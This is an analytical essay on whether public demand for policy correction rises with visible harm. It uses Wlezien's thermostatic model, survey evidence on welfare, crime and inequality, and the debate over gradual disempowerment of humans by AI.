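# Does public demand for correction rise with visible harm? Thermostatic opinion, attention cycles and focusing events

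## The claim that visible harm brings its own correction

Three ideas from political science bear on whether harm to the public leads, through public opinion, to policies that reduce the harm. In the thermostatic model, people want less additional policy once government supplies more of it, and more once government supplies less. Anthony Downs described the issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem surges and then fades, often with the problem unsolved. A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event, such as a large oil spill, that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that draws attention to a problem.

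Since 2025 that question has also mattered in a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps of reliance on AI, rather than through an abrupt AI takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people able and willing to contribute. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, those in charge lose that reason, and people's ability to steer the systems weakens. This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm replaces staff because its competitors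 have done so, a ministry automates its decisions to save money, and each step may look sensible to the person who takes it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, together, these steps could permanently deprive people of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a natural objection to their argument: "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" They answer "Not necessarily", arguing that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another and weaken the feedback through which people object. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026 that he often hears the same objection, phrased as "we won't let it get to that point".

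### The reply as an argument

The reply that visible harm brings its own correction combines several linked claims about politics, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Growing reliance on AI harms people.
2. People notice the harm.
3. They attribute it to a cause that government can act on.
4. They demand that government act.
5. An opportunity to act arises.
6. Policy changes.
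7. The change reduces the harm.

The conclusion is that society corrects course before the loss of influence becomes permanent. A dangerous road junction is a small-scale example of the same chain. Cars collide, and residents see the wrecks. They blame the missing traffic light and ask the council for one. The council funds it in its spring budget, and collisions fall. If the residents had blamed careless drivers instead, the chain would have stopped at the third premise, and nobody would have asked the council for anything even though everyone knew about the collisions.

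Each step depends on the one before it, so modest doubts about the steps can make the whole chain unlikely to hold. If the first premise is granted and each of the other six has an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) of holding once the previous one does, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A defender of the reply can reasonably answer that a lasting harm gives people many tries. With a fresh and independent 26 per cent chance every year, the chance of at least one success in ten years is 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or about 95 per cent. This result requires the tries to be independent and ten years to be available. If the same obstacle blocks the chain every year, for example because nobody can trace the harm to its source, repetition adds very little. If the harm becomes irreversible in year four, the later tries do not count.

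Scholars of democracy make a similar argument. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, sets out the view that a democracy can enforce its own rules only if citizens recognise threats to it and vote out the politicians responsible. But she notes that officials can subvert institutions gradually, under the guise of democratic values, so citizens may not see the early steps as threats. Her worry concerns the second premise above.

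### Who makes the reply, and its strongest version

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the fullest scholarly statement of this claim in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes things worse, as when firms gain power by automating and use it to automate further, and that they include hardly any organised opposition. He thinks this is implausible because periods of disruptive technological change have repeatedly produced resistance. His examples range from the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who struck for rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations.

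This supports only part of the full chain, though. Jedlička argues against the picture of a smooth, passive slide, and a society can avoid such a slide without correcting anything. He expects mobilisation on both sides. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could form a bloc with money and political power to defend it against groups who know the technology mainly through lost work or lost autonomy. The mechanisms he describes don't establish which side would win.

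Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely on something like the claim that visible harm brings its own correction, without stating it as a general law. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will spread through society slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and recommends that governments build resilience. They take the term from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It covers both preparation, such as early warning systems and duties to report incidents, and the response once harm has occurred. They sound most confident when discussing companies that cut corners on safety to beat their rivals. They write that such races are "highly amenable to well-understood regulatory interventions", and cite American garment factories,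 meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and aircraft. In each industry, companies could leave the cost of poor safety to customers or workers, and the race ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clearer how much their approach requires of government. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up essay from September 2025, they write that policymakers will have to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts", and that resilience has a role in dealing with diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they hold that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harm that has already occurred. There are good reasons for that standard, including the liberty of people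 who have done nothing wrong. But it depends heavily on the second and third premises, since a government that waits for demonstrated harm needs somebody to see the harm and trace it. They also admit in the same essay that "we are not great at normal policymaking", which bears on the later premises.

The stronger form of the reply draws on all of these writers and assumes less than a general faith that people wake up in time. It does not require most citizens to understand what is happening, or anyone to foresee the harm. A trade union, a court or a few reporters can start the correction, and politicians who want to win office have a motive to take up any suffering that their opponents have ignored. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that AI does its good and its damage when organisations deploy it, so people can intervene at many points between the laboratory and the effect. Jedlička expects the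 European Union, China and the United States to follow separate paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent". For that outcome, correction has to fail nearly everywhere, and a country where it works can serve as a model for the rest.

Duvenaud, who is sceptical that visible harm brings its own correction, told 80,000 Hours that the biggest reason for hope is that people will have AI advisers that can forecast what is good for them and help them "tame our government". He doubts that this is enough, because people may all see a bad outcome coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as he thinks happens with wars. He also thinks a government has little reason to let citizens keep AI systems that are good at organising opposition to it.

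Finally, the strong form requires that the ability to correct survives, but not that each correction is a good one. A clumsy law is enough if the public can still demand a better one next year. This makes the reply considerably easier to defend than the claim that democracies solve their problems promptly.

### Sudden or gradual, concentrated or diffuse

The speed of a harm and its spread are separate properties, though people who doubt the reply often treat them as one when they say that the harm in question is slow and spread out. A harm is sudden or gradual depending on how it arrives over time, and concentrated or diffuse depending on how it is distributed across people. A diffuse harm affects many people so slightly that few of them have a strong reason to act on it. All four combinations occur in everyday life.

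| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A gas explosion destroys one block of flats. | A card network fails for an afternoon, and millions of shoppers cannot pay. |
| **Gradual** | Dust from a quarry damages the lungs of its workers over twenty years. | Traffic thickens each year, and every commuter in a city loses a few more seconds a day. |

Gradual harm and diffuse harm affect different links in the chain. Gradual harm mainly hinders notice, because no single day looks much worse than the day before, and opportunity, because there is no moment at which a legislature has to respond. Diffuse harm mainly weakens demand. Suppose a practice costs the public £10 million a year. If the loss falls on 100 people, each loses £100,000 and will hire a lawyer, call a newspaper and turn up at every meeting. If it falls on 10 million people, each loses £1. They may all know about the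 loss and resent it, but not enough to write to their representative. The quarry workers are in nearly the opposite position, because they have a strong reason to act once they know about the harm, but it may take perhaps two decades for them to find out.

Correction may also depend on whether people can trace a harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually connect the damage to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms that critics attribute to social media feeds are much harder to trace to the feeds, researchers still dispute them, and regulators have been slow to act. But a crash is also sudden and concentrated, while the alleged harm of a feed is gradual and diffuse, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the different responses.

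Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, but only some of its harms are diffuse. When AI takes over most of the paid work in one trade, such as commercial illustration, the loss falls on a group of people who know one another and may have a union. When governments come to depend less on their citizens' taxes and labour, the loss falls on everybody and nobody can measure it. The reply could therefore be right about the first kind of harm and wrong about the second. The second kind might not even feel like harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, and note that the prosperity could mask the shift.

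### Concern, salience and demand

The fourth premise, that people demand action, raises a further difficulty because several different states of mind can be taken for demand. Concern is worry about a condition, or the belief that it is bad. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote, regardless of which side they take. Demand for a particular policy is the wish that government do something specific, such as license a product or compensate people who lose their jobs.

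Demand, salience and concern can each exist without the others. Someone may favour a ban on leaf blowers for twenty years without ever considering it when voting, which is demand without salience. Taxation may decide an election in which half the voters want higher taxes and half want lower ones, so salience is high but the public as a whole favours neither direction. Concern is the easiest of the three to find, since telling an interviewer that something worries you takes little effort.

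Surveys measure concern, salience and demand with different questions. Imagine a poll of 1,000 adults in which 700 say that AI worries them. When asked to name the country's most important problem, a common but rough gauge of salience, 20 name AI. When asked whether they would support a law requiring companies to test AI products before sale, 600 say yes. The same people can consistently give all three answers. A newspaper that prints the first figure will report that the public is alarmed. A legislator who looks at the second will conclude that she can ignore AI and keep her seat. The third looks like demand, but the question named only one policy and mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives. Suppose the interviewer had instead asked the 700 worried respondents what they wanted done, and 250 wanted a ban on replacing staff with AI, 200 wanted compensation for displaced workers, and 250 wanted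 government to keep out because they trust it even less than the companies. Concern would be widespread, but none of these responses would have majority support even among the worried.

Jedlička writes that differences of attitude rarely produce protest or other collective action by themselves; people also need a shared account of what is wrong and who is responsible. He adds that whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more politically than whether AI caused them. The public can therefore blame the wrong cause, and may then press hard for a policy that does not reduce the harm.

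Even a clear demand for "more" regulation is hard to interpret without knowing how much already exists. A respondent who wants one modest rule will ask for more regulation when there is none and stop asking once that rule passes, even though her worry and the amount of regulation she wants have not changed.

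## How public demand for policy responds to policy: the thermostatic model

The respondent who stops asking for regulation once her one modest rule passes behaves as the thermostatic model predicts. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien developed the model and tested it on American opinion about federal spending in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He found that it holds clearly for defence and more weakly for social programmes taken together. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues think the theory needs limits, but in *Beyond the Thermostat* they still call it the leading explanation of how public opinion changes over time. The model resembles the reply that visible harm brings its own correction, since both describe a public that pushes government back towards what people want.

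### The two equations

Imagine lining up all citizens by how much they want government to spend on defence. Wlezien lets the person in the middle of the line represent the public. The amount that person would like is the preferred level, P*, and the amount government actually provides is P. The relative preference, R, is the difference between them:

R = P* − P

If R is positive, the public wants more than it has. If R is negative, it wants less. Subtracting last year's values from this year's gives the same relation for changes:

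change in R = change in P* − change in P

Suppose P* is 100 and P is 80, so R is 20. If government adds 15, R falls to 5, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. If government adds 30 instead, R falls to −10 and the public wants cuts. Demand can also rise without a change in policy. If P* rises to 110 while P stays at 80, R rises from 20 to 30.

Wlezien assumes only that some people want more spending than others, and that people roughly notice what government does. He says it "would border on the absurd" to suppose that they have an exact sum in mind.

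The second equation describes how government responds. In its simplest form,

change in P = b × R

where b is policy responsiveness, the share of the gap that government closes in a year. Real governments also respond to their own supporters, to lobbyists and to the state of the budget, so the equation leaves a lot out. Soroka and Wlezien (2009), in *The Thermostatic Model*, a chapter of their book *Degrees of Democracy*, treat the two directions as parts of one system. If people took no notice of policy, they argue, politicians would have little incentive to give them what they want, and a poll showing that people wanted "more" would contain little useful information.

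Together the equations form a loop in which a gap leads government to act, and the action shrinks the gap.

### The test on American spending

Wlezien's 1995 study tests the first equation. His opinion data came mainly from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey in which American adults said whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various categories. He filled gaps in 1979 and 1981 with other pollsters' results for the same question, which gave him yearly series from 1973 to 1991 for six categories: defence, big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare.

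Between a quarter and a half of respondents, depending on the category and year, chose "about the right amount". Wlezien measured R by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and called the result net support. If 45 per cent say too little and 20 per cent say too much, net support is 25 points.

He measured policy by the yearly percentage change in inflation-adjusted appropriations, the sums Congress authorises. Comparable figures for the social programmes began in 1976, so his statistical analysis covers 1977 to 1991.

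The preferred level was harder to measure, because no survey included a question about it. For defence, Wlezien instead used hostility towards the Soviet Union, which would plausibly move P*. Americans had rated Russia in surveys on a scale from −5 to 5. He subtracted the percentage who liked the country from the percentage who disliked it, and assumed that people would want a stronger military when this figure rose. For social programmes, he used the public's expectations about business conditions over the next five years, because earlier research had found that Americans favour more government activity when they are optimistic about the economy.

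The table gives his main estimates.

| What changes | Estimated effect on net support for spending |
|---|---|
| Net dislike of the Soviet Union rises by 1 point | +0.66 points for defence in the same year, and +0.60 the year after |
| Defence appropriations rise by 1% | −2.70 points for defence |
| Appropriations for a single social programme rise by 1% | −0.03 points for that programme, too small to tell from zero |
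| Welfare appropriations rise by 1% | −0.14 points for welfare |
| Appropriations for all five social programmes together rise by 1% | −0.18 points for each programme |

The defence equation also has a constant term of 11.53. If attitudes to the Soviet Union did not change and Congress left the defence budget flat in real terms, net support for more defence spending would rise by about 11.5 points a year. A real increase of 4.3 per cent would hold support steady, since 4.3 × 2.70 is about 11.5. An increase of 10 per cent would lower support by about 15 points. Something like this happened in the early 1980s. Americans wanted much more defence spending, President Reagan raised it sharply, and support for further increases fell considerably over the next few years.

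The result depends on only fifteen yearly observations and a single proxy for P*. But the Reagan build-up alone does not explain it. When Wlezien dropped 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, the coefficient was still −2.46. The most obvious source of error would hide the negative relation rather than create it. If Congress raises the budget because the public wants more, spending and support will tend to rise together.

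On social programmes, people responded to total spending but not to the amounts Congress gave education or health individually. A 1 per cent change in the total moved them about one-fifteenth as much as the same change in the defence budget. Wlezien argues that people did not respond to individual programmes because news about them is scarce. A voter may hear that Reagan cut "social programs" without learning what happened to the education budget. Better-educated people responded more strongly to social spending, while people at all levels of education responded to defence spending. The model worked even less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration. The estimate for crime was −0.09, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

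Wlezien also found that when fear of the Soviet Union raised the public's preferred level of defence spending, support for social spending fell. The reverse did not happen. So demand for action on a slow problem can weaken because people have started to worry about another one, even though the first is as bad as before.

### Britain, Canada and a longer American record

Soroka and Wlezien, who began working together in 2001, extended the model from the United States to Britain and then Canada. Coggins and colleagues summarise the resulting book as showing that citizens in all three countries ask for change, get some of it, and ask for less when governments go too far. The response extends well beyond the small group who follow politics closely. Drawing on that work, Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2016) report in *The Clues in the News* that people respond more on issues that are highly salient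 to them. People respond less in federal systems, apparently because it is harder to see what policymakers are doing when several levels of government share the job.

Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, studied why American opinion on different programmes tends to rise and fall together. They used responses to the same survey question, asked about education, the environment, health and welfare between 1973 and 2019. About half of the movement in the four series was common to all of them, and the rest was specific to each.

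They considered several explanations. People's preferred levels of spending might move together, or Congress might change all the budgets at once, with people responding to each change. People might instead respond to total social spending, or simply to which party holds the White House. A mixture of these explanations fitted the data best. Preferred levels rose with national income. An extra $100 billion of total social spending (in 2012 dollars) lowered net support by about 2.4 points, while spending on the particular programme had no reliable additional effect after accounting for the total. Net support was also about 3 points lower under a Democratic president. Education was an exception, with no reliable response to spending, national income or the president's party.

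When the public responds to total spending across policy areas, demand for fixing a specific problem may fall even though the problem remains. If Congress expands health care, for example, Americans may want less additional spending on the environment even though pollution has not decreased.

Van Hauwaert and colleagues also show how easily an analyst could miss the thermostatic effect. Between 1976 and 2019, social spending and national income rose almost in step. When they left income out of their equation, the effect of spending changed sign, so that more spending seemed to go with slightly more demand. This can happen because, in the first equation, R may hardly move if P* and P both rise. Someone who looks only at P and R will then conclude that the public does not respond to policy.

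### How people learn what government has done

Few voters read the federal budget, so they must learn about spending in some other way. Neuner and colleagues tested whether newspapers could inform them, using defence as a case. They searched about 52,800 articles on defence from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, from 1980 to 2015, using a computer to find sentences in which a word about spending appeared near a word such as "increase" or "cut". They scored each upward sentence +1 and each downward sentence −1. The yearly totals followed the real budget fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68, and pointed in the wrong direction in only 6 of 32 years.

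The researchers then paid about 1,350 people online to read articles from this collection and report what they had learned. Only 57 per cent of individual readers' answers were right about whether spending was changing, and 79 per cent of those were also right about the direction. Averaged over many readers, though, the answers matched the articles' content well.

Neuner and colleagues also looked at national election surveys from 1982 to 1992, which asked people what they wanted government to do about defence spending and what they thought it was doing. Changes in the budget predicted what people thought was happening, but this effect disappeared once the researchers added their measure of news coverage, which suggests that people had learned about the changes from the news. People who thought spending was going up were less likely to want an increase.

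Defence is an easy case, as Neuner and colleagues acknowledge. Reporters can give a change in the defence budget as a single figure, and defence is nearly always in the news. They expect much weaker results on issues that attract little attention and where government acts mainly through regulation. A rule about what companies must disclose or test has no comparable figure to report.

Soroka and Wlezien later extended their analysis to 17 newspapers and six television stations. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they said they had found that news coverage affected opinion on defence, welfare and health, but not on education or the environment. Soroka said that every outlet did "a pretty bad job" of tracking environmental spending. People also took time to adjust, because they responded more to reports accumulated over several years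 than to the latest change. These findings are problems for the optimistic reply, since many environmental harms are gradual and diffuse, and the public seems to have been least well informed about what government was doing about them.

### Issues on which the parties disagree

Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, admire the thermostatic model but doubt that people know even the little about policy that it requires. They propose a simpler mechanism called the implied thermostat. Most Americans know which party holds the White House and know roughly that Democrats want government to do more and Republicans want it to do less. They can therefore guess the direction of policy without following it. For example, the public took President Obama's health law to be liberal because a Democratic president championed it and Democrats cast almost all the votes for it.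 Yet the law relied on private insurers, and its central requirement had come from a conservative think tank.

Coggins and colleagues use an invented example to show how this shortcut produces cycles in opinion. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers are further right, the Democrats govern at 30 and the Republicans at 70. A third of voters sit to the left of both parties, a third between them and a third to the right of both. Under the Democrats, only the left-hand third says that government should do more. When the Republicans take over, the middle third joins them, and the share asking for more government rises from 33 to 67 per cent, even though no voter has changed their mind about the ideal policy.

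The mechanism can only work where the parties regularly take opposite sides. Coggins and colleagues tested this with 66 series of opinion on particular policies, some reaching back to the 1940s, by checking whether opinion moved away from the position of the president's party. Opinion moved away on 20 of the 21 issues that consistently divide the parties, such as taxation, health and defence, though only about half of these movements were statistically significant. It did not reliably move away on any of the ten issues that divide the parties only occasionally, which include crime, Social Security, education and space.

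Support for equal rights for black Americans, women and gay people followed neither pattern. It rose by roughly four to seven points a decade whichever party governed. Government did more for equality over this period, but people did not respond by wanting less. Atkinson and colleagues call such issues cultural shifts. In terms of the first equation, P* kept rising. Younger generations began with more favourable views, and people of every generation also changed their minds as they aged. Thirty-five per cent of Americans born before 1895 thought that civil rights leaders were moving at about the right speed or too slowly, compared with 75 per cent of those born in 1959 or later.

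Soroka and Wlezien argued that people respond thermostatically on issues that matter to them. Coggins and colleagues reply that people care a great deal about crime and Social Security, but opinion on these issues still does not follow the pattern because the parties send no clear signal. They acknowledge that they sorted issues into types using their own judgement, so their results illustrate the theory more than they prove it. Wlezien's studies offer some support, since education, crime and space also fit the model poorly there. But the president's party cannot be the whole explanation, because when Van Hauwaert and colleagues added it to their equation, the estimated response to social spending fell only from 2.4 to 2.1 points per $100 billion.

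If the party account is even partly right, a new problem will not set off a thermostatic response at first if the parties have not taken settled positions on it. Opinion could still change, but for reasons other than which party is in power.

### Where harm enters the model

Neither equation includes a measure of harm. A household thermostat responds to the temperature of the room, but the public in Wlezien's model responds to policy, more like a householder who checks how hard the boiler is running and doesn't directly check how cold the room is. If conditions get worse and government does nothing, P stays the same, so R changes only if P* does.

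Harm can therefore raise demand only by raising P*. Let H stand for the amount of harm and h for the amount by which one more unit of harm raises the preferred level of policy. If nothing else moves P*, the first equation becomes

change in R = h × change in H − change in P

The optimistic reply needs h to be greater than zero, which the thermostatic model does not establish. Even if every result in this section is right, h could still be zero for a particular harm if people do not notice it, do not blame it on anything government controls, or do not trust government to deal with it. It could even be negative if the harm makes people give up on government.

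Wlezien's proxies for P*, the public's preferred level of policy, give mixed evidence on whether worsening conditions raise demand. Preferred defence spending rose when people felt more threatened by the Soviet Union, as the reply would predict. But preferred social spending rose when people were optimistic about the economy, so it fell in hard times, when more people need help. Settling the general question requires direct evidence on crime, the economy and inequality.

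The first equation also implies that demand falls when government acts, whether or not the action works. Suppose sewage is fouling a river. Voters want 100 inspections a year and the authorities carry out 60, so R is 40. The authorities then increase inspections to 100, and R drops to zero. If the sewage comes from a pipe that no inspector visits, the river stays just as dirty, but voters no longer demand more inspections. That demand returns only if voters look at the river and decide that 100 inspections were too few, and they might instead decide that inspections are a waste of money.

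People also respond to what they believe government has done. Wlezien found that Americans responded to appropriations, before they could have seen the results, and not separately to outlays, the money that agencies later spend. Neuner and colleagues found that news reports shaped people's beliefs about spending, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a change of president may be enough to change people's beliefs about what government is doing. A government that announces a bold programme and then neglects it could satisfy much of the demand for one, at least until the neglect is reported.

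This weakens the strongest form of the reply, which counts on the public to demand a better law after a clumsy one. The public may still be able to demand a better law but want one less, because the clumsy law has already lowered R.

### A sudden harm and a gradual one, worked through

Suppose, though, that people do notice a harm and that P* rises with it. The two equations then contradict the idea that a thermostat would catch a sudden harm but miss a gradual one. In the illustration below, which uses invented numbers, government closes a quarter of the gap each year, so b is 0.25.

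In the sudden case, a disaster raises P* by 20 at once, so the gap is 20 in the first year. Government closes a quarter of the remaining gap each year, which leaves 15, then 11.25, and so on towards zero.

In the gradual case, P* rises by 2 every year, so the gap in the first year is 2. Government closes a quarter of it, leaving 1.5, and then P* rises by another 2, so the second year's gap is 3.5. The gap keeps growing, but by less each year, because government does more as the gap widens.

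| Year | Gap after a sudden rise of 20 | Gap with a rise of 2 every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

The gap in the gradual case settles where government closes exactly as much each year as the harm opens. If g is the yearly rise in P*, that happens when b × R = g, so

R = g / b

With these numbers the gap settles at 2/0.25, or 8. Policy then rises by 2 a year, as fast as the public's wishes do, and runs four years behind them. If the government were less responsive, with b at 0.05, policy would still follow the public's wishes, but the gap would grow to 40 and the lag to twenty years.

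Now suppose the gradual rise stops after ten years, when P* has risen by 20 in total, as in the sudden case. The gap, added up over all the years until it closes, is 80 in both cases. The gap from gradual harm is smaller at its largest but lasts longer, and the public goes without the same amount of policy overall. Gradualness alone therefore does not defeat the reply.

Steady growth in P* is also realistic. Wlezien calculated from the constant terms in his equations that the spending Americans wanted rose by about 4 to 8 per cent a year in real terms. In the 2022 interview he gave a lower figure of 2 to 3 per cent, and said that net support rises whenever real spending grows more slowly than that. Van Hauwaert and colleagues expect policy to follow P* over the long run. The net support they measured mostly varied around a level instead of growing without limit, which is consistent with that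 expectation.

Real governments follow public opinion less closely than the second equation implies. American opinion moved in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. Wlezien points out that if policymakers had responded only to the public, such gaps between the policy people wanted and the policy they had would have closed quickly. He has since suggested that one reason they last is that a party in office moves policy towards its own supporters and past the average voter, who then wants some of it undone.

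Correction that works may also be hard to see in a poll. Once the gap has settled at 8, a pollster who asks every year whether government is doing too little will get the same answer each time, even as both the harm and the policy grow. The answers would be just as steady if nobody had noticed the harm and government had done nothing.

In this model, government keeps up with a growing harm only if P* rises each time the harm gets slightly worse. If people come to regard each year's conditions as normal, P* stops rising. Government then closes the remaining gap and the public stops asking for more, while the harm continues to grow.

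## Whether worse conditions raise demand for government action

Nobody can directly observe h, the amount by which harm raises the level of policy people want. But American surveys go back far enough for researchers to check what happened to opinion when the economy weakened, crime rose or incomes grew more unequal.

### Hard times and support for welfare

Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, observe that Americans' net support for welfare spending has stayed roughly level even though spending has risen over the years. The rise in spending should have lowered demand for more, so something must have been increasing the amount of welfare that Americans want.

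Differences between individual respondents explained little of the change in support for welfare spending over time, while economic conditions explained a lot. Part of the public's preference was pro-cyclical, meaning that people wanted more welfare spending in good times, and part was counter-cyclical, meaning that they wanted more in bad times. Rising income inequality lowered support.

A recession can therefore move P* either way. Suppose, using invented figures, that rising unemployment adds 4 points to the welfare spending people want, because more of them see a need for it, and that falling incomes subtract 3, because they feel less able to pay. Demand then rises by 1 point. If incomes fall further and subtract 6 points instead, demand falls by 2, even though conditions are worse.

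Earlier studies disagree in a way that fits this picture. Durr (1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to study policy mood, a summary of how liberal or conservative the public is on domestic policy. Like Wlezien, he found that optimism about the economy made Americans more liberal, which broadly means that they wanted government to do more. But Barnes and Troeger (2015) cite research by Erikson and colleagues in which rising unemployment made Americans more liberal. They also cite a British study in which unemployment raised support for spending on education but not on health, and an American study covering about forty years in which recessions made little difference. Durr and Erikson could both be right, because expectations about the future are different from current unemployment.

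People who lose their own jobs respond more clearly. Margalit (2013) found that left-leaning and right-leaning Americans who lost their jobs during the financial crisis moved closer together in their views on welfare, but the change faded soon after they found work again. The public as a whole became less supportive of welfare spending over the first four years of the Great Recession.

The two findings are compatible because most people keep their jobs in a recession. If 5 per cent of adults lose work and their support for welfare rises by 20 points, that alone raises national support by 1 point. A fall of 3 points among the other 95 per cent would more than cancel the rise. The question is not settled, however, because *Public Support for the American Welfare State* (2016), a conference paper covering the recession and the thirty years before it, reports a strong link between economic loss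 and attitudes to the welfare state, contrary to some of the earlier research.

### Crime and punishment

Crime offers better evidence for the reply that visible harm brings its own correction. In *The Public's Increasing Punitiveness and Its Influence on Mass Incarceration*, Enns (2014) combined national survey responses from 1953 onward into a measure of public support for being tough on crime, which he calls punitiveness. He compared it with the yearly change in the incarceration rate, the share of the population behind bars. This comparison is close to the second equation of the thermostatic model.

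Appel (2014), in *The Key To Emptying Prison Cells*, quotes a passage in which Enns reports a correlation of 0.82 between the two. Two series can move together by chance or because something else drives both, so Enns also controlled for the crime rate, illegal drug use, economic inequality and the strength of the Republican Party, and the relationship remained. In *The U.S. public's support for being tough on crime* (2014), a summary of the research, he suggests two ways public opinion may have affected imprisonment. Voters passed some harsh laws themselves, such as "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders. Legislators who needed public support to win re-election passed others.

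The effect is smaller than the correlation suggests. PoliSciData's *How Rising Public Punitiveness Drives Mass Incarceration in America*, a short summary of the study, reports an estimate that imprisonment could have been 20 per cent lower if punitiveness had not risen. The incarceration rate grew fivefold between the early 1970s and 2000, so a rate 20 per cent lower in 2000 would still have been four times its earlier level.

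*Incarceration Nation* (Enns 2016) argues that politicians mostly followed public demand for action on crime rather than stirring it up. Internal memos from Richard Nixon's 1968 presidential campaign suggest that he took up crime as an issue because polls showed that voters were worried about it. Presidential speeches and congressional hearings on crime also came after changes in public punitiveness.

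The findings above concern the step from opinion to policy, and the earlier step, from crime to opinion, needs separate evidence. Enns finds that opinion was still related to imprisonment after controlling for crime, but this does not show how much of the change in opinion came from crime. The timing is at least consistent with opinion responding to crime. The public grew more punitive when crime rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 2014, after crime had fallen from the 1990s, Americans were becoming less punitive.

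It is harder to say whether people were following crime itself or news of crime. People know about burglaries on their own street, but they learn about crime in the rest of the country from the news. When crime and coverage rise together, opinion could be following either. Telling which requires a period when they diverge, such as one when crime falls but coverage stays the same. Enns's comparison of punitiveness with imprisonment does not separate the two, so it cannot show how much the public would have responded to a rise in crime that reporters ignored.

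Some explanations of public support for harsh punishment give crime a smaller role. Friends of Justice's *The source of American punitiveness* (2012), a post by a group that campaigns against mass incarceration, describes a test of three explanations by the criminologists Unnever and Cullen. The first attributes this support to a fear that crime is increasing, combined with distrust, the second to a belief that morals are declining, and the third to hostility towards racial minorities. If the second or third is largely right, demand for punishment could rise even if crime did not. There is also evidence that states toughened their sentencing laws in response to support among white people but not among black people, which complicates the idea that "the public" got what it wanted.

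### Income inequality

A well-known theory by the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard predicts that inequality corrects itself in a democracy, because the voter in the middle of the income range gains more from redistribution as the incomes of the rich rise further above her own. Suppose five people earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, and the government taxes all income at 20 per cent and shares the proceeds equally. The middle earner pays £6,000 and gets £6,000 back. If the top income rises to £150,000, she still pays £6,000 but gets £10,000 back, which gives her a new reason to vote for the tax even though her own income has not changed.

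Kelly and Enns (2010), in *Inequality and the Dynamics of Public Opinion*, found the opposite in American data from 1952 to 2006, using policy mood and a separate measure of support for welfare. Club Troppo's *The self vindication of privilige* (2010), a blog post that reproduces a summary of the study, reports that when inequality rose, mood became more conservative and opposition to welfare grew. *UT professor finds economic inequality is self-reinforcing* (2010), a University of Tennessee account of the research, reports that both rich and poor became more conservative. If that is right, h is negative for inequality, and each increase in inequality makes the public less inclined to reverse it.

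The finding depends on a statistical method called the general error correction model. In its simplest form, with Y for mood and X for inequality, the model is

change in Y = α₀ + α₁ × last year's Y + β₀ × change in X + β₁ × last year's X + error

Here β₀ measures the immediate effect of a change in inequality, and β₁ measures the continuing effect of its level. The coefficient α₁ is normally negative, which moves mood back towards equilibrium. Suppose β₀ is zero, β₁ is −0.6 and α₁ is −0.2. If inequality rises by one point and stays there, mood falls by 0.6 points in the following year. It then falls by less each year, as the α₁ term offsets more of the effect, and eventually settles 3 points below where it started (0.6 divided by 0.2).

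Two series that drift for decades can look related when they are not. The political scientists Taylor Grant and Matthew Lebo reanalysed the data and concluded that inequality had neither a short-term nor a long-term effect on mood. To show how easily the method could mislead, they replaced the explanatory variables with beef consumption, coal emissions, deaths from tornadoes and the acreage planted with onions. These variables also seemed to predict Americans' views on government.

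Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Don't jettison the general error correction model*, replied that Grant and Lebo had skipped a necessary test. Before interpreting the long-run result for series that drift in this way, researchers have to test for cointegration, meaning that the series may separate for a while but return to a stable relationship. None of the eight regressions using onions and similar variables passed this test, while the simplest version of Kelly and Enns's model did. In simulations where researchers first checked whether the opinion series drifted, the test wrongly found a relationship about 5 per cent of the time, the error rate researchers normally accept.

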